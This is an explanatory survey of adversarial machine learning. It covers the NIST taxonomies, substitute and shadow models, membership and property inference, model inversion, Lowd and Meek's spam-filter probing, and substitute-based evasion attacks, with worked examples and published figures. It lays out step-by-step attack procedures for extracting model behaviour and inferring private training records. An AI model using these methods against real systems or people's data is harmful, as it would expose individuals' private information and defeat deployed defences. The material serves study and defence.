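# Attacks on machine learning models during training and after release: substitute models, shadow models and what outputs reveal

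## Attacks during training and attacks after release

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Some attackers want a system to fail, while others want information, such as a working copy of a private model or the names of the people whose data trained it. An attacker who wants information can obtain training data before or during training, or send inputs to the model after its release and study the outputs.

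### What a model retains of its data

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which main procedure a patient will undergo. It collects 10,000 past records, with details like age, sex and diagnosis, and labels each one with the procedure the patient had. These labelled records are the training set. A training algorithm goes through them many times and adjusts the parameters a little at each step to bring the model's outputs closer to the labels. The result is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes, which here are the procedures.

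A classifier usually outputs a probability for each possible class, called a confidence, and the confidences add up to 1. For one patient, it might output 0.7 for a hip replacement, 0.2 for a knee replacement and 0.1 for everything else. The loss measures how far the output is from the label, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss small. A common loss is −ln(p), where p is the confidence in the correct class. If the model gives the correct procedure a confidence of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30.

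The algorithm lowers the loss on the 10,000 records in the training set. The loss on other patients usually falls too, but by less, and when the gap is wide the model overfits. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) reports such a gap in a classifier trained with a Google cloud service on 10,000 records of hospital stays in Texas. Choosing among 100 procedures, the classifier picked the correct one for 66% of the records in its training set and 51% of the records outside it. A model that overfits tends to give higher confidences on its own training records, so its outputs can help an attacker tell which records were in the set. Overfitting is a common cause of such leaks, though Shokri and colleagues note that it is not the only one.

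The word "inference" has two meanings in this field. In "inference stage", it has the engineer's meaning of running a finished model on new inputs. In the names of attacks, such as "membership inference", it has the statistician's meaning of deducing something hidden from something visible. Membership inference attacks take place during the inference stage, so the two meanings are easy to confuse.

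### NIST's division of 2019

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes technical guidelines, including several attempts to give this field a common vocabulary. The first was NISTIR 8269, a draft of October 2019. Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, drew on more than a dozen earlier surveys and sorted attack techniques by the stage at which they happen:

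- Training stage
  - Data access: the attacker obtains some or all of the training data, and can use it to build a substitute model.
  - Poisoning: the attacker alters the data or the model itself.
- Inference stage
  - Evasion: the attacker makes a small change to an input so that the model misclassifies it.
  - Oracle attacks: the attacker sends inputs, observes the outputs and deduces facts about the model or its data.
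    - Extraction recovers the model's parameters or structure.
    - Inversion reconstructs features of the data.
    - Membership inference decides whether a given record was in the training set.

An attacker who gains access to a model's training data can use it later for evasion attacks. Many evasion methods calculate how the loss would change if the attacker nudged each feature of the input, which requires the model's parameters. An attacker who lacks the parameters of the target model (the model under attack) can train a substitute on the copied data and use the substitute's parameters instead. He can then design misleading inputs offline, discard the ones that fail and submit only the promising ones. This relies on transferability, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another that does the same task. An attacker can also build a substitute through an oracle attack,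 by collecting the target's outputs for his own inputs and training on those pairs. Tabassi and colleagues say that evasion is difficult to defend against once an adversary can build a substitute.

Attacks also differ in how much of the target the attacker can see. An attacker with black-box access sees only outputs, which may include the full list of confidences or just the top label. One with white-box access also sees the parameters. "Gray box" covers the cases in between, such as knowing the model's design but not its parameters. The 2019 draft is unclear about where stolen data fits. It allows a black-box attacker to hold samples of the training data, but also lists training data among the things a gray-box attacker may know. It is simpler to treat access to the model and possession of data separately, because an attacker can have either without the other.

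NIST withdrew the draft by Tabassi and colleagues on 8 March 2023 and published the first draft of a successor, NIST AI 100-2, the same day. The successor became final in January 2024. Its March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), arranges the same attacks differently. It still records the stage of an attack, but it divides attacks on classifiers and other predictive models mainly by the attacker's objective: making the system unavailable, corrupting its outputs, or getting at private information. Evasion falls under corrupted outputs. Membership inference, model extraction, data reconstruction and property inference fall under privacy. Property inference means deducing a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of women among the hospital's patients. The oracle attack is no longer a class and remains only as "query access",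 one of six capabilities that an attacker may have.

Vassilev and colleagues also leave out data access as a separate attack, and the only training-stage attacks they list are forms of poisoning. They treat someone who reads the training data without changing it merely as an attacker with more knowledge, although they say such knowledge can be crucial for stronger attacks. They discuss substitute models under evasion, in a passage on attacks that transfer between models. Sorting attacks by objective suits a defender who wants to know what he could lose. The 2019 division makes it easier to follow stolen records from the database to the substitute model, since it counts copying the data as an attack in its own right.

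Tabassi and colleagues wrote that inversion may allow an adversary to reconstruct data from the training set. The newer text, by Vassilev and colleagues, is more careful. They classify inversion as a reconstruction attack but explain that it produces a representative of a class, similar to the training examples, and cannot directly recover the examples themselves.

Vassilev and colleagues also have a separate scheme for generative models, which produce text or images. It adds a fourth objective, bypassing the restrictions a developer has placed on a model's use. The vocabulary is still changing. In a bulletin of 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of a new edition, which focuses on attacks on AI agents, and invited comments until 18 December.

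### Substitute models and shadow models

Substitute models and shadow models are easy to confuse because an attacker trains both to imitate the target. They differ in how the attacker uses them.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines a substitute model as a network that mimics the target, the model someone wants to attack. A good substitute gives the same answers as the target on as many inputs as possible, or at least is misled by the same inputs. The attacker may rehearse evasion attacks on it or simply keep it as a free copy of a paid service. It doesn't need to share the target's design. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) requires only that a substitute in an evasion attack solve the same classification problem and that the attacker know its parameters.

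An attacker trains a shadow model on records he chose, so he knows exactly which records are members of its training set. He compares its outputs for members with its outputs for other records, then uses the differences to infer which records were in the target's training set. He usually does this by training an attack model, a classifier that labels each record "in" or "out". A shadow model can be useful even if its predictions for many individual records differ from the target's, provided that membership affects both models' outputs in much the same way.

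Even specialists use the names loosely. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues defines a shadow model as one whose training set the attacker knows, as Shokri and colleagues do. But their main text also applies the term "shadow ML model" to a model that served as a substitute. Researchers trained it and used what they learned from it to get past the email filter of the security company Proofpoint.

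An attacker can build either a substitute model or a shadow model from stolen data or from similar data, so the origin of the training data does not determine which kind a model is. Stolen records are the obvious material for a substitute, and the 2019 draft addresses this case. But *Practical Black-Box Attacks Against Machine Learning* (2016) reports substitutes that needed only 800 queries to the target. Attacks prepared on them succeeded 96.19% of the time against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google. Vassilev and colleagues cite other researchers who trained groups of substitutes without querying the target.

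Attackers have just as wide a choice of data for shadow models. Shokri and colleagues assumed that the attacker has none of the target's training records, only data from a similar population or a noisy version of the real data, and they pointed out that any overlap with the target's records would make the attack work better. A survey, *Inference Attacks* (2024), adds the case of federated learning, in which several parties train one model together while each keeps its own data. A dishonest party already holds records much like everyone else's. An attacker with no data can synthesise some, using the target's outputs as a guide.

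### Two attackers and one hospital

A contractor copies 4,000 of the 10,000 patient records before the hospital trains its classifier on all 10,000. An outside user has no access to the database, but the hospital has put the trained model online, so he can send it any record and read the confidence scores it returns.

| | Contractor with 4,000 copied records | Outside user with queries only |
|---|---|---|
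| Knows about the data | 4,000 members and their labels; nothing certain about the other 6,000 | The format of a record, and perhaps some general facts about patients |
| Knows about the model | Nothing, unless he can also send queries | The confidences for every record he submits |
| Can build a substitute by | Training on the copied records and labels | Submitting records and training on the model's answers |
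| Can build shadow models by | Training on some copied records and holding others back | Using similar records from elsewhere, or synthetic ones |
| Can try evasion by | Designing inputs on the substitute, then finding a way to submit them | Designing inputs on a substitute, or searching with repeated queries |
| Can test membership by | Looking in his own files, for 4,000 patients; for anyone else he needs queries | Submitting the patient's record and judging the confidences |
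| Can try extraction by | No means, without queries | Deducing parameters or design from many answers |

The contractor becomes much more dangerous if he also gets an account on the website. He can then submit some of his 4,000 known members, along with records he knows the hospital never had, and compare the target model's confidence on the two groups. Because he can measure this difference directly on the target, he may not need shadow models. The outside user has to build them because he starts with no confirmed members.

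### Membership concerns one record

One sentence in the 2019 draft is misleading about the outside user's goal. Tabassi and colleagues write that a membership inference attack determines whether data points "belong to the same distribution as the training dataset". Elsewhere they describe a test of whether an individual was in the dataset, and they allow either meaning in their glossary. The question in the research is narrower, as Shokri and colleagues start with a given record and ask whether it was in the training set.

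A distribution is, roughly, the population the records come from. Suppose the hospital had 20,000 similar patients and randomly chose the 10,000 for its training set. All 20,000 belong to the same distribution, so a perfect test of whether a patient belongs to it would give a positive result for every one of them and would not show which 10,000 the hospital used.

Shokri and colleagues distinguish facts about a population from facts about members of the training set. If a model reveals that people with some visible trait tend to have a certain disease, anyone can use that pattern to make inferences about a person with the trait, even one whose records the hospital never held. No choice of training records would prevent this, because a useful model has to capture such patterns. Membership inference concerns what the model reveals about the people in its training set beyond these general patterns,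 and it can seriously harm an individual. For example, if a model deals with a particular disease and its training set consists of patients who have it, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the set also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

### Measuring a membership attack

A membership attack gives each record a score, such as the target's confidence in the correct procedure, and the attacker flags every record that scores above some threshold as a member. If the outside user tests 100 members and 100 non-members, he might flag 60 of the members and 20 of the non-members. His true positive rate, which Shokri and colleagues call recall, is the share of members he flags, here 60%. His false positive rate is the share of non-members he flags, here 20%. His precision is the share of flagged records that are members, here 60 of the 80, or 75%.

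Precision depends on the proportion of members among the people tested. If the outside user tries the same attack on 100 members and 1,000 non-members, with the same two rates, he flags 60 members and 200 non-members, and his precision drops to 23%. Shokri and colleagues tested on equal numbers of members and non-members, where guessing gives a precision of 50%. Members would be a much smaller proportion of a whole city's patients, so an attacker who tested them all would have much lower precision than in a balanced test.

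The true and false positive rates also change when the attacker moves the threshold, so researchers often report one number that covers all thresholds, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The AUC equals the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Suppose three members score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The member has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

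A model can have a serious leak even when an attack's AUC is close to 0.5. If an attack scores 10 of the 1,000 patients in the training data above every non-member and scores everyone else at random, its AUC is 0.505, barely better than guessing. With a high enough threshold, it still identifies those ten patients with no false positives.

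## The first attacks, 2005 to 2015

Between 2005 and 2015, researchers developed early forms of model extraction, membership inference, property inference and model inversion. They attacked spam filters, tables of genetic statistics and a drug-dosing formula, which were simple targets by today's standards. In most cases the owners had shared something they considered harmless, such as an average over hundreds of people or a finished model.

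### Learning a spam filter from its yes-or-no answers

A linear spam filter multiplies each feature of a message by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Earlier work on how spammers would adapt had assumed that spammers knew all the weights. Lowd and Meek (2005) called this unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* and asked what a spammer could find out by sending messages to a test account and noting which ones the filter blocked.

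If the features are continuous, like the share of capital letters in a message, the spammer can work out the weights from these yes-or-no answers alone. He starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers.

1. He turns the blocked message into the delivered one, changing one feature at a time. The feature whose change flips the answer must have a non-zero weight. With n features, this takes at most n queries.
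2. He sets the size of that feature's weight to 1. He is free to do so because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no decision, so only the ratios matter.
3. He adjusts the same feature, halving the range each time, until the message only just passes. Then he moves the feature one unit further to the safe side, which puts the total 1 below the threshold in his units.
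4. For every other feature, he changes the value until the filter blocks the message. If this takes a change of t, the weight is 1/t.

Suppose a filter blocks a message when 4a + b exceeds 20. The spammer finds feature a first and calls its weight 1. A message with a = 3 and b = 8 totals exactly 20 and just passes. He lowers a to 2, then raises b until the filter blocks the message just above b = 12. A change of 4 in b offset a change of 1 in a, so b has a quarter of a's weight. Each extra digit of precision takes only a few more queries.

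The filters that Lowd and Meek tested used yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears, which a spammer can't change gradually. They proved that, for such filters, even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the result is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. They therefore looked only for a way to disguise one particular spam message with few word changes. Their algorithm starts from a legitimate message and removes its differences from the spam one at a time, or replaces two differences with one, as long as the filter still delivers the message. They proved that the resulting disguise needs at most twice the minimum number of word changes.

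Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages and gave a simulated spammer a dictionary of 23,000 words. Disguising a spam message took a median of 23 word changes and 261,000 queries against the first filter, and 10 changes and 119,000 queries against the second. Using a list of the 1,000 most common words instead cut the queries to about 25,000 and 10,000. In 16% of the runs on the first filter and 28% on the second, the attack could not start because no swap of words in the body of the email changed the filter's answer. A provider would probably notice 100,000 test messages, but Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse and expected that a spammer with some knowledge of the field would need far fewer. A service that returns confidence scores reveals much more with each answer, and from 2016 attackers used these scores to set up and solve equations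 for a model's parameters.

A year later, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) divided attacks into two kinds, and later taxonomies built on this division. An attack is causative if it changes what a model learns by influencing its training data, and exploratory if it leaves the training alone and seeks information, for example by probing the model. The spammer's queries are exploratory, and what NIST later called poisoning is causative. The paper also separated attacks that slip something harmful past a system from attacks that cause so many errors that the system's owner has to switch it off. Its scheme had no category for stealing private data, but it warned that an adversary might be able to infer confidential facts about the training set from a model's decision boundary, the border between inputs with different labels.

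Barreno and colleagues also doubted that secrecy would protect a model. Some designers tried to hide which features their systems used, but Barreno and colleagues assumed that an attacker would at least know the learning algorithm and might then learn enough from a few well-chosen probes. They suggested watching for clusters of queries near the decision boundary, but called their proposed defences speculative.

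### Finding one person in pooled DNA

The earliest striking case of membership inference came from genetics. To find the genes behind a disease, researchers compare patients with healthy people at hundreds of thousands of places in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. Each place is called a SNP (single nucleotide polymorphism) and usually has two variants, A and B. Many studies published the share of A at each SNP in each group instead of individual records, partly to protect the participants. Geneticists and forensic scientists assumed that nobody could pick one person out of these averages.

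Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that this was wrong. Everyone has two copies of most of the genome, so one person's share of A at a given SNP is 0, 0.5 or 1. Call this share Y. Let M be the share of A in the pool and Pop the share in a reference population of similar ancestry. For each SNP, the test computes

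D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

D is positive when the person is closer to the pool than to the reference population. For someone outside the pool, D averages about zero. A member's own DNA has pulled the pool slightly towards him at each SNP, so his average is above zero.

The pull is tiny. Suppose a man has two copies of A at a SNP where the reference share is 0.30. If he is one of 100 people in the pool, the expected share there is 0.307, so D is 0.700 − 0.693 = 0.007. Chance differences among the other 99 people are several times larger than this, so one SNP is worth almost nothing as evidence. Homer and colleagues therefore combined all the SNPs in a standard t-test:

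T = mean(D) / (SD(D) / √s)

Here s is the number of SNPs and SD is the standard deviation. If D averages 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.04, then 100 SNPs give a T of 0.75, which could easily be due to chance. With 50,000 SNPs, T is about 17, which is too large to be due to chance.

Homer and colleagues mixed DNA from known people and ran the test on the mixtures. Some pools contained DNA from 41 or 47 people. Others included 184 more people, and each person of interest contributed as little as 0.15% of the DNA. The test found every member of these pools and flagged no outsiders. In mixtures of only two people, it also flagged close relatives of the contributors. The test separated members from outsiders as well with 50,000 SNPs as with all 500,000, and simulations suggested that it would still work with 1,000 people in the pool.

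The attacker needs the person's DNA profile, obtained elsewhere, and a reference population that matches the pool's ancestry. The reference population approximates what the pool would look like without the person. Shadow training, introduced in 2016, makes a similar comparison for machine learning models.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran some of the main public databases. On 25 August 2008, four days before the paper came out, it moved the pooled results of individual studies behind an application process. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium in England and the Broad Institute in Boston also took such data down. In a fact sheet, NIH (2008) explained that an attacker would need at least 10,000 SNPs from the person and would learn only that the profile was in the dataset, and so whether it belonged to the patients or to the comparison group. Identifying someone as one of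 the patients would still reveal their diagnosis.

Ten years later, on 1 November 2018, NIH reopened access to the summary results of most of the studies it supports (NIH, 2018). Two officials explained in NIH's *Access to Genomic Summary Results* that they judged the risk low and the benefit to research large, and that they knew of no case in which anyone had used the method outside research meant to demonstrate it. This is weak reassurance, since someone who ran the test privately would leave no trace. NIH kept the option of restricting access for sensitive studies, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatised traits.

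### Properties of a whole training set

Companies that sold trained classifiers needed to keep their training data secret. The algorithms behind speech recognition were public, so better training data was often why one product beat its rivals. *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, 2013) showed that a competitor could learn facts about the training data from a classifier's parameters. Shipping the finished classifier had seemed safe because the law forbade copying it and its parameters looked like meaningless numbers.

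The attacker first picks a property to test for, such as "all the speakers had an Indian accent". He assembles many training sets, about half with the property and half without, and trains a classifier on each one, using the same algorithm as the target. He writes out each classifier's parameters as rows of numbers and labels every row according to whether its training set had the property. He then trains another classifier, called a meta-classifier, to predict the labels from the rows. Finally, he gives the meta-classifier the target's parameters, and it predicts whether the target's training set had the property. He can repeat the procedure for as many properties as he likes.

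Ateniese and colleagues tried this on a speech recogniser built from hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of hidden states that produce sounds. They used 11,137 recordings from VoxForge, an open collection labelled with each speaker's accent. The recogniser never used the accent labels in training. It had a separate model for each phoneme (a basic sound of the language), and each model became one row of data for the meta-classifier, with 25 means and 25 variances of the sound measurements. The meta-classifier, a decision tree, classified 922 of 1,016 test rows correctly, or 91%. When it classified a row as Indian, it was right 75% of the time. The researchers then kept only the five phonemes that best separated the accents, which raised accuracy to 97% and precision for Indian rows to 95%.

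Their other target was a support vector machine that distinguished web traffic from domain-name lookups. They trained 70 such classifiers, 35 on web traffic that went only to Google's search engine and 35 on web traffic with no Google connections. A support vector machine stores the training examples nearest the boundary, and these stored examples were the rows given to the meta-classifier. The meta-classifier classified 96% of the 5,291 rows correctly, but this is less impressive than it looks because the task was largely to recognise Google traffic.

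The scores in both experiments are for single rows, not whole classifiers. A majority vote over a classifier's rows might do better, but Ateniese and colleagues don't report one. They also chose extreme cases, where either all of the training data had a given property or none of it did, and they acknowledge that nobody is likely to sell a classifier trained on such lopsided data. It is harder to tell a training set that is 60% women from one that is 50% women.

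The attack requires white-box access and knowledge of the learning algorithm. Ateniese and colleagues considered both assumptions reasonable, because vendors often advertise their algorithms and a buyer can extract a classifier from installed software. They didn't try the attack on a commercial product because they had no legal permission.

They also argued that differential privacy does not stop this leak. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a small ε means strong protection. A defender usually achieves this by adding random noise at one of three points:

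- If he adds noise to the data, the attacker can still learn the properties of the noisy data, which is what the classifier was trained on.
- If he adds noise to the outputs, an attacker who has the software can switch it off.
- If he adds noise during training, the classifier must still learn to classify well, so the broad patterns survive.

For the last case they trained 70 clustering models, with and without differential privacy. In their plots, the cluster centres for training sets with Google traffic are clearly separate from the others, even with the noise. They give no accuracy figure for an attack on these models and don't state ε.

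The definition of differential privacy is stronger evidence than the plots. Suppose a hospital's training set has 6,000 women and 4,000 men. Turning it into a set with 4,000 women and 6,000 men means removing 2,000 records and adding 2,000 others. Each of these 4,000 steps may change a probability by a factor of up to e^ε. Even at a very strict ε = 0.01, these factors multiply to e^40, or more than 10^17, so the guarantee does not prevent an attacker from telling the two sets apart. It protects individual records, whereas the share of women is a property of the whole set.

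Neural networks were harder to attack this way because an enormous number of parameter lists can represent the same network. Reordering the units within a layer changes the list but not the network's outputs, and a meta-classifier has difficulty recognizing the lists as equivalent. In 2018 Karan Ganju and colleagues addressed this by sorting the units into a standard order, or by using a meta-classifier that ignores their order. Later attacks used only queries and didn't need the parameters. The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists both kinds of attack and notes that several papers found differential privacy ineffective against property inference.

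### Reconstructing inputs from a model

Medical researchers often keep patient records private but publish the models they fit to those records. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, asked what such a model reveals. They studied warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding. The dose depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, so researchers had published a linear formula that predicts the dose from a patient's genes, age, height and other details.

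Fredrikson and colleagues ran the formula backwards, an attack they named model inversion. The attacker knows a patient's actual dose and some background, such as age and race, and wants to know a gene variant. He also knows how common each variant is and how large the formula's errors tend to be. He tries every possible variant, calculates the dose that the formula would predict, and gives the variant a weight:

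weight = (probability of an error that large) × (frequency of the variant)

If other details are missing, the attacker tries all their values too and adds up the weights for each variant. He then picks the variant with the largest total.

For example, suppose a patient takes 3 mg a day. Given her other details, the formula predicts 6 mg for variant G/G, 4.5 mg for A/G and 3 mg for A/A, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 mg. Relative to a perfect match, the likelihood of her real dose is 0.14, 0.61 and 1 for the three variants. If the variants have frequencies of 36%, 34% and 30%, multiplying each likelihood by its variant's frequency gives weights of 0.05, 0.21 and 0.30. A/A is therefore the most likely variant, with a probability of about 54%, even though it is the rarest of the three.

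The formula came from the records of 2,644 patients. Inversion predicted the VKORC1 variant correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. A model that Fredrikson and colleagues trained directly on the records to predict the variant was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than inversion. For CYP2C9, neither inversion nor the directly trained model was more accurate than always guessing the most common variant.

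*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) showed how to reconstruct a person's face from a face recognition model that outputs a confidence for each person's name. A photograph has some 10,000 pixels, so the attacker can't try every possible image. Instead, the attacker picks a name and searches for the image that gives it the highest confidence. Each step of the search calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the confidence, then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. This took as little as 1.4 seconds for the simplest of three models. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then used the reconstructed image to try to pick the person out of a line-up. For the simplest model, they were right more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled workers were right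 close to 95% of the time. They did worse with the two more complex models, but still far better than guessing.

### Is inversion a leak about the training set?

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected in a 2016 essay that the warfarin attack reveals a fact about people in general. VKORC1 affects the dose that anyone needs, including people whose records were not used to fit the formula. Shokri and colleagues, who distinguish facts about a population from facts about members of the training set, made the same objection. Fredrikson and colleagues' figures largely support it, since inversion predicted VKORC1 only 3 percentage points more accurately for patients in the training set than for others.

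Their own test of differential privacy supports this. With ε at 1 or below, the gap between members and others disappeared and inversion was only about 5 points better than guessing. But in simulated clinical trials, patients whose doses came from formulas with ε of 5 or below had up to 1.26 times the risk of death they would have had on the usual fixed starting dose. The formula is useful because it links gene to dose, so noise that hides the link also makes the dosing worse.

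Shokri and colleagues also objected that inversion produces a kind of class average, which resembles a person in the face attack only because every photograph in the class shows the same person. When they ran the attack on a network trained to recognise ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the resulting images were unrecognisable. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) describes earlier attempts to invert neural networks as unconvincing, and introduces a method that produces much more realistic faces using an image generator trained on public pictures. Some of that realism must come from the public pictures, so a sharper face doesn't by itself prove that the attacked model leaked more.

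Part of the attack survives these objections. If each class is one person, the class average is a likeness of that person, and someone who has only a name may have no other way to get a likeness. The 3-point gap for warfarin was also real, since it held up over 100 different splits of the data. However, an attacker could not tell which of his guesses had benefited from it.

A less famous experiment in the 2015 paper provides the best evidence of leaks about people in the training data. The model-hosting company BigML let users download decision trees trained on survey answers, with counts of how many respondents had followed each path. Fredrikson and colleagues used these counts to infer how people had answered questions about infidelity and pornography, given their other answers. The older warfarin method had a false positive rate of almost 60% on the pornography question. With the counts,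 the attack produced no false positives on either of two trees for people known to have taken the survey, but its precision was significantly worse for people who had not.

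## Substitute models built from training data, 2013 to 2026

The early attacks on spam filters and dosing formulas began with a finished model. An attacker who obtains training data can start earlier, by training a substitute model. Tabassi and colleagues called this a data access attack in 2019. Researchers had been studying such substitutes since 2013, but nearly always with data that resembled the target's training set rather than data stolen from it.

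### The attack step by step

The usual aim is evasion, and an altered input made for this purpose is called an adversarial example.

1. He copies all or part of the target's training set, or collects similar records if he can't.
2. He chooses an architecture, meaning the type of model and, for a neural network, the number and size of its layers. It should suit the kind of input.
3. He trains the substitute and checks it on records he held back.
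4. He takes an input and calculates the substitute's gradient, a list of numbers that shows how fast the loss would rise if he increased each feature. He then changes the features in the direction that raises the loss, up to some limit on the total change.
5. He tests the altered inputs on the substitute and submits the ones that work to the target.

Apart from the theft, the target's owner has nothing to notice until the attacker sends the inputs tested on the substitute. Lowd and Meek's spammer, by contrast, had to run every test on the filter itself. However, an input that fools the substitute may not fool the target.

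### A substitute from 100 PDF files

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used substitute models to attack detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's structure. The researchers trained each detector on half of a collection of 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. The attacker knew the keywords and the type of classifier, but not its parameters or training files. He trained his substitute on 100 other files, a fifth of the number used to train the target, with the labels the target assigned to them. The true labels worked about as well, since the target classified almost all of the files correctly.

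The attacker could only add keywords, because removing content tends to break a PDF. When he knew a linear detector's parameters, five to ten additions were almost always enough to get a malicious file through. With only the substitute, his success rate was slightly lower. Neural networks were harder to evade at first. Their scores were almost flat far from the boundary, so the attacker couldn't use the gradient to choose which keywords to add. Biggio and colleagues got around this by also moving each malicious file's keyword counts towards those of known harmless files.

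The attacker's 100 files came from the same collection as the target's training files, which made them an unusually good match. An attacker who gathered their own PDFs might do worse.

### Networks with no training images in common

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested whether adversarial examples depend on the particular images a network was trained on. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half and a third network on the other. They then looked for the smallest distortions of test images that would make each network misclassify all of them, and tested the distorted images on the other two networks.

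These results are for the distortions made for one of the networks. The enlarged distortions have the same direction, but their average size per pixel is about 0.1 instead of 0.06, on a scale where black and white differ by 1.

| Network that received the images | Errors, smallest distortions | Errors, enlarged distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Different layer sizes, same half of the data | 26.2% | 98% |
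| Same layer sizes, other half of the data | 5.9% | 43% |

The networks normally misclassified about 2% of test images, and random noise of the same size as the distortions raised this to less than 3%. A transfer rate of 5.9% is therefore low, but higher than noise alone would explain. Across all pairs of networks trained on different halves of the data, the enlarged distortions caused error rates of 22% to 50%. Having the same training images helped the attack more than having the same layer sizes. This suggests, based on only three small networks, that stolen records are more useful to an attacker than similar ones.

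### Labels from the target itself

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that an attacker who can query the target needs only a small seed set of plausible inputs, such as ten images of each digit, rather than a large data set.

1. He asks the target to label every input in the set.
2. He trains a substitute on the inputs and labels.
3. He makes a new input from each old one. If x is the old input, the new one is x + λ·sign(g), where g shows how each pixel affects the substitute's confidence in the target's label. Every pixel moves by the same small amount λ, up or down.
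4. He adds the new inputs to the set and starts again.

The new inputs follow the directions in which the substitute's output changes, because more labels there are most useful for correcting it. Substitutes trained on random noise images failed to learn. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. In one calculation, enlarging only a random sample in later rounds cut the number of queries over ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600.

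The main test was against MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks on customers' data. The researchers uploaded 50,000 digit images and got back a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, which they could query but not inspect. One substitute started from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits that the researchers had written on a laptop trackpad. A substitute can be a poor classifier and still be useful for evasion. These two reached 81.20% and 67.00% accuracy, but the target misclassified 84.24% and 78.72% of the inputs crafted using them. In a separate test on traffic signs, a substitute with 60% accuracy produced inputs that transferred at least as well as those from substitutes with 71%.

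In the tests on Amazon and Google, using 2,000 queries instead of 800 and choosing the inputs better raised the success rate against Google from about 89% to 97.72%. These rates come from favourable conditions. The researchers had uploaded the digits themselves and accepted default settings, so they were not attacking a product that either company sold. Amazon's documentation also revealed that its model was a logistic regression, a simple linear type, and the substitute behind the 800-query result was the same type. The attacks changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on the scale from black to white, which is clearly visible but leaves the digit readable.

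Papernot and colleagues also found that substitutes defeat a group of defences known as gradient masking. These defences make the target's output almost flat around ordinary inputs, so that its gradient is useless to an attacker. One of them, defensive distillation, trains a network on another network's confidences. It stopped attacks that used the target's own gradient, but not attacks that used a substitute, because the substitute's gradient was still useful.

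Adversarial training, in which the defender adds correctly labeled adversarial examples throughout training, did better. When the target was trained on changes of 0.3 per pixel, attacks of that size from a substitute succeeded 1.31% of the time, and attacks of 0.4 succeeded 10.30% of the time. When the target was trained on changes of 0.15, attacks of 0.3 succeeded 38.54% of the time.

### A few images and no queries

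*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) describes an attack that also needs no queries. The attacker has at most 20 images from two classes, none of them from the target's training set. An ordinary classifier trained on so few images mostly memorises them, and attacks crafted on it barely transfer to other models. Eight well-known image classifiers still classified 81.29% of the attack images correctly on average.

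The researchers instead trained an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. They picked one image from each class as a prototype and trained the network to output the prototype of the input's class, which requires features that separate the two classes. Inputs crafted using the best version reduced the eight classifiers' average accuracy to 31.26%.

For comparison, they also crafted inputs on a standard network trained on the same 1.2 million images as the targets, as an attacker who had copied the entire training set could. Those inputs reduced the targets' average accuracy to 36.26%, so the attack using 20 images was slightly more effective. The comparison favours the small substitutes because only their attack included a final step to improve transfer.

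Attacks using small substitute models, each trained on ten face images, cut the accuracy of Clarifai's commercial celebrity recogniser from 100% to 15.40%. Attacks using a face recognition model trained on millions of images cut it to 14.29%. The gap widened when the researchers allowed only smaller changes to the images, with accuracy falling to 33.67% under the small substitutes and 21.85% under the large model. Using small substitutes is also laborious, since the attacker trains a new one for every image he wants to alter.

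### Why inputs transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple rule for small changes. The attacker takes a step of size ε in the direction of the substitute's gradient. The target's loss then rises by about

ε × cos θ × (length of the target's gradient)

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

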